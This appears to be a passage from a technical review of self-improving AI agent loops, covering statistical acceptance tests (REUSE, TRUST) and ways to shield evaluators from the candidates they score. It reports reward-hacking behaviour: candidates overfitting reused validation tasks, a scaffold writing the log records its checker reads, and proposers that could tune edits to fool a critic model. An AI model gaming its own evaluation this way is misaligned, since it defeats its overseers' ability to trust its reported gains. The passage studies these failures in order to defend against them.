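*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why a self-improvement loop accepts changes that don't help. The loop picks the best of several noisy scores, it tests repeatedly, and earlier results on the validation set shape later candidates. The first two would happen even with new tasks every round, and standard statistical corrections handle them.

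A small example shows how much this adds. Suppose a validation set has 100 yes-or-no questions, and a proposer that knows nothing submits 25 random answer sheets. The best should score about 60% by luck. If the proposer learns all 25 scores, it can do better by reversing every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, then answering each question by majority vote. Each sheet now matches the answer key about 54% of the time, and the vote scores about 66%. On new questions it would score 50%. A correction for 25 tests doesn't cover the final sheet, because the proposer used the scores to make it.

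A scaffold proposer usually receives far more than scores. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, ran a stress test that used the same 20 HotpotQA questions to write edits and to judge them. The loop accepted any edit that raised the score on those questions. On average over five runs, the validation score rose by 24.44 points. The test score rose by 5.06 points after one round, then fell to 2.15 points below its starting value after ten.

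One edit shows how an agent can get worse while its score improves. The agent had failed a question about a Lady Gaga remix album, so the proposer stored that question and its answer in memory. The agent then got the question right. But the memory also came up for other questions containing the word "album", and whenever it did, the scaffold gave the agent fewer passages to read. On a test question about a Korean band, the agent no longer received the passage it needed. Across the test set, the agent did worse on 13 questions and better on none.

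### Acceptance tests with guarantees

Accepting an edit simply because it scores higher is risky, even with separate validation questions. In another of Gao and colleagues' runs, one edit was an instruction for a programming agent to stop once its program passed the first example in the problem. On 40 validation problems, four scores rose, two fell and 34 stayed the same. The loop accepted the edit, and the score on 300 test problems dropped from 75% to 67%.

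A sign test would not have supported accepting the edit. If the edit made no difference, each of the six changed problems would be equally likely to improve or worsen, and the probability of four or more improving would be 22/64, or 34%. *PACE* (2026) brought statistical acceptance tests to self-evolving agents, but its guarantee covers one decision at a time. RRSI's noise floor, described earlier, also allows for chance but has no guarantee.

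Sun and colleagues' method, REUSE, gives a guarantee for the whole run. The proposer learns only whether each candidate was accepted, never its score. The evaluation set can then influence later candidates only through the list of past decisions. The number of possible lists is finite, so REUSE divides its allowed error α among all of them. In round t, after p acceptances and with K candidates per round, each comparison may use

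$$\delta_{t,p}=\frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}\,K^{p+1}}.$$

With probability at least 1 − α, every accepted change is then a real improvement, provided two assumptions hold. First, the evaluation tasks must be a random sample of the intended tasks, independent of everything the search started with. A public benchmark could violate this if the proposer saw it in training. Second, the proposer must receive only the decisions from the evaluation, so it needs other tasks to learn from and can't read the traces that made Meta-Harness's proposer so much better.

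Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a loop that improves an ordinary machine-learning program for classifying forest types. With 2,000 evaluation examples and 30 runs, accepting the best-scoring candidate each time led to 75 false improvements, about 19% of those accepted. REUSE accepted none, but the final accuracy gains were almost the same, at 7.04 and 7.02 points. The false improvements were apparently too small to do much harm in this problem, and the main benefit of REUSE was knowing which gains were real.

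Gao and colleagues' method, TRUST, requires less certainty and accepts more edits. It treats each validation task as a bet against the claim that the edit lowers the score by at least ten points. Suppose it starts with $1 and always stakes half its money. A task that only the new scaffold solves multiplies the money by 1.61, a tie by 1.06, and a task that only the old one solves by 0.5. A tie counts slightly in the edit's favor because it is evidence against a large drop. In the first of 30 rounds, TRUST by default accepts the edit once the money reaches $100. Six wins and 34 ties would bring it to $110, while four wins, two losses and 34 ties would bring it to about $11.

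In practice, TRUST averages four different stakes, and a language model adjusts how much evidence each edit needs. TRUST also requires more evidence when it reuses tasks from earlier rounds. The guarantee assumes that this correction is large enough, but Gao and colleagues have no way to calculate the right size from data. Their setting allows for reused tasks inflating the score of an edit at the tolerance limit by two points. In the stress test, which had far fewer questions, the gap between validation and test scores grew by an average of 2.7 points per round.

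Across three benchmarks and two models, the share of accepted edits that failed to help fell from 45.6% under simple acceptance to 2.8% under TRUST. The average final gain was 24.8 points, compared with 23.6. The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results, since it ensures only that at most 30% of accepted edits, on average, lose ten points or more. The starting scaffolds contained deliberate faults, such as an instruction to answer with the first title on the page, so large improvements were easy to find and confirm. Similar methods may do worse on a scaffold that is already good.

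*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) combines published statistical methods to apply a shrinking error budget to a model that edits its own scaffold, but the paper states that the combination isn't proved safe.

### What a guarantee costs in tasks

The number of tasks needed to confirm an improvement of Δ grows with the certainty required. If d is the share of tasks on which the old and new scaffolds differ, REUSE needs roughly

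$$n\approx\frac{2d\,\ln(2/\delta_{t,p})}{\Delta^2}.$$

In a search that tests one candidate per round with α = 0.05, confirming a five-point gain takes about 810 tasks in the first round if the new scaffold's results differ from the old one's on 20% of tasks. In round 20, after three acceptances, confirming the same gain takes about 3,100. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, and many scaffold searches use fewer than 100.

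Strict tests on small samples tend to reject everything. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, one method that limits the chance of any false acceptance accepted no edits in 30 runs, and another accepted three. TRUST needs at most 40 tasks per round, from a pool of 200, because it tolerates small losses. With that tolerance set to zero, it accepted nothing either. Even with the tolerance, TRUST accepted only 11% to 21% of the edits that would have improved the test score, depending on the benchmark and model.

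A search with 50 tasks can't realistically guarantee against small losses. The same statistics can still show that a four-to-two result is weak evidence, and a final test on untouched tasks takes much less work than certifying every step.

### Protecting the evaluator

All these methods rely on each attempt being scored correctly. The cache policy that evicted nothing would score 95.6 on any sample of tasks, so REUSE would accept it. Resampling also can't identify neutral code or show why a scaffold works. A flaw shared by a whole benchmark, such as the LiveMath answer that was always right, shows up only on tasks built differently.

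The first defense is to keep the evaluator out of the candidate's reach. Wei and colleagues froze the model, the simulator, the success checks and the evaluation code, and let the proposer edit only what lay between the model and the robot. Freezing the checking code isn't enough if the candidate writes the record that the code checks, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's missing log markers showed. In Xu's system, a fixed program outside the scaffold calls the model, runs its commands and records everything, so editing the scaffold can't alter the log. Xu also added the reference answers and grading tests only after the agent had finished, so the agent couldn't read or delete them.

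The evaluator should also check every output against the conditions that a valid answer must meet. A cache policy must keep no more tokens than allowed, a schedule must contain every transaction, and a sorted list must contain the numbers it started with. These checks take little compute, and they work best when the evaluator measures the quantity instead of accepting the candidate's report, as the simulator did with declared memory. However, someone has to think of each condition. A search can help, since every exploit that people find suggests another check, much as Hillis's parasites found the inputs that networks couldn't sort.

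Some conditions, such as a ban on edits specific to one benchmark, are too vague to check with code. A language model can judge these, but it is safer to use it as a filter than as a scorer, because a search drifts toward whatever a scoring model overrates. A filter can only reject, so a candidate that fools it must still compete on a score from another source. RRSI's critic filters candidates before scoring. Xu applied a filter afterward, using a script to flag suspicious behavior in the evaluation records and other agents to examine the flagged cases. Any confirmed cheating would have scored zero, but the agents confirmed none.

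A filter can still fail if a search tries often enough. If a critic wrongly passes 5% of bad edits and its mistakes are independent, at least one of 20 bad edits gets through with probability

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64.$$

If the proposer is told exactly why the critic rejected an edit, its next attempt could target the critic's wording instead of the fault. Sun and colleagues' rule of returning only the decision would limit this, but it would also give an honest proposer less to learn from.
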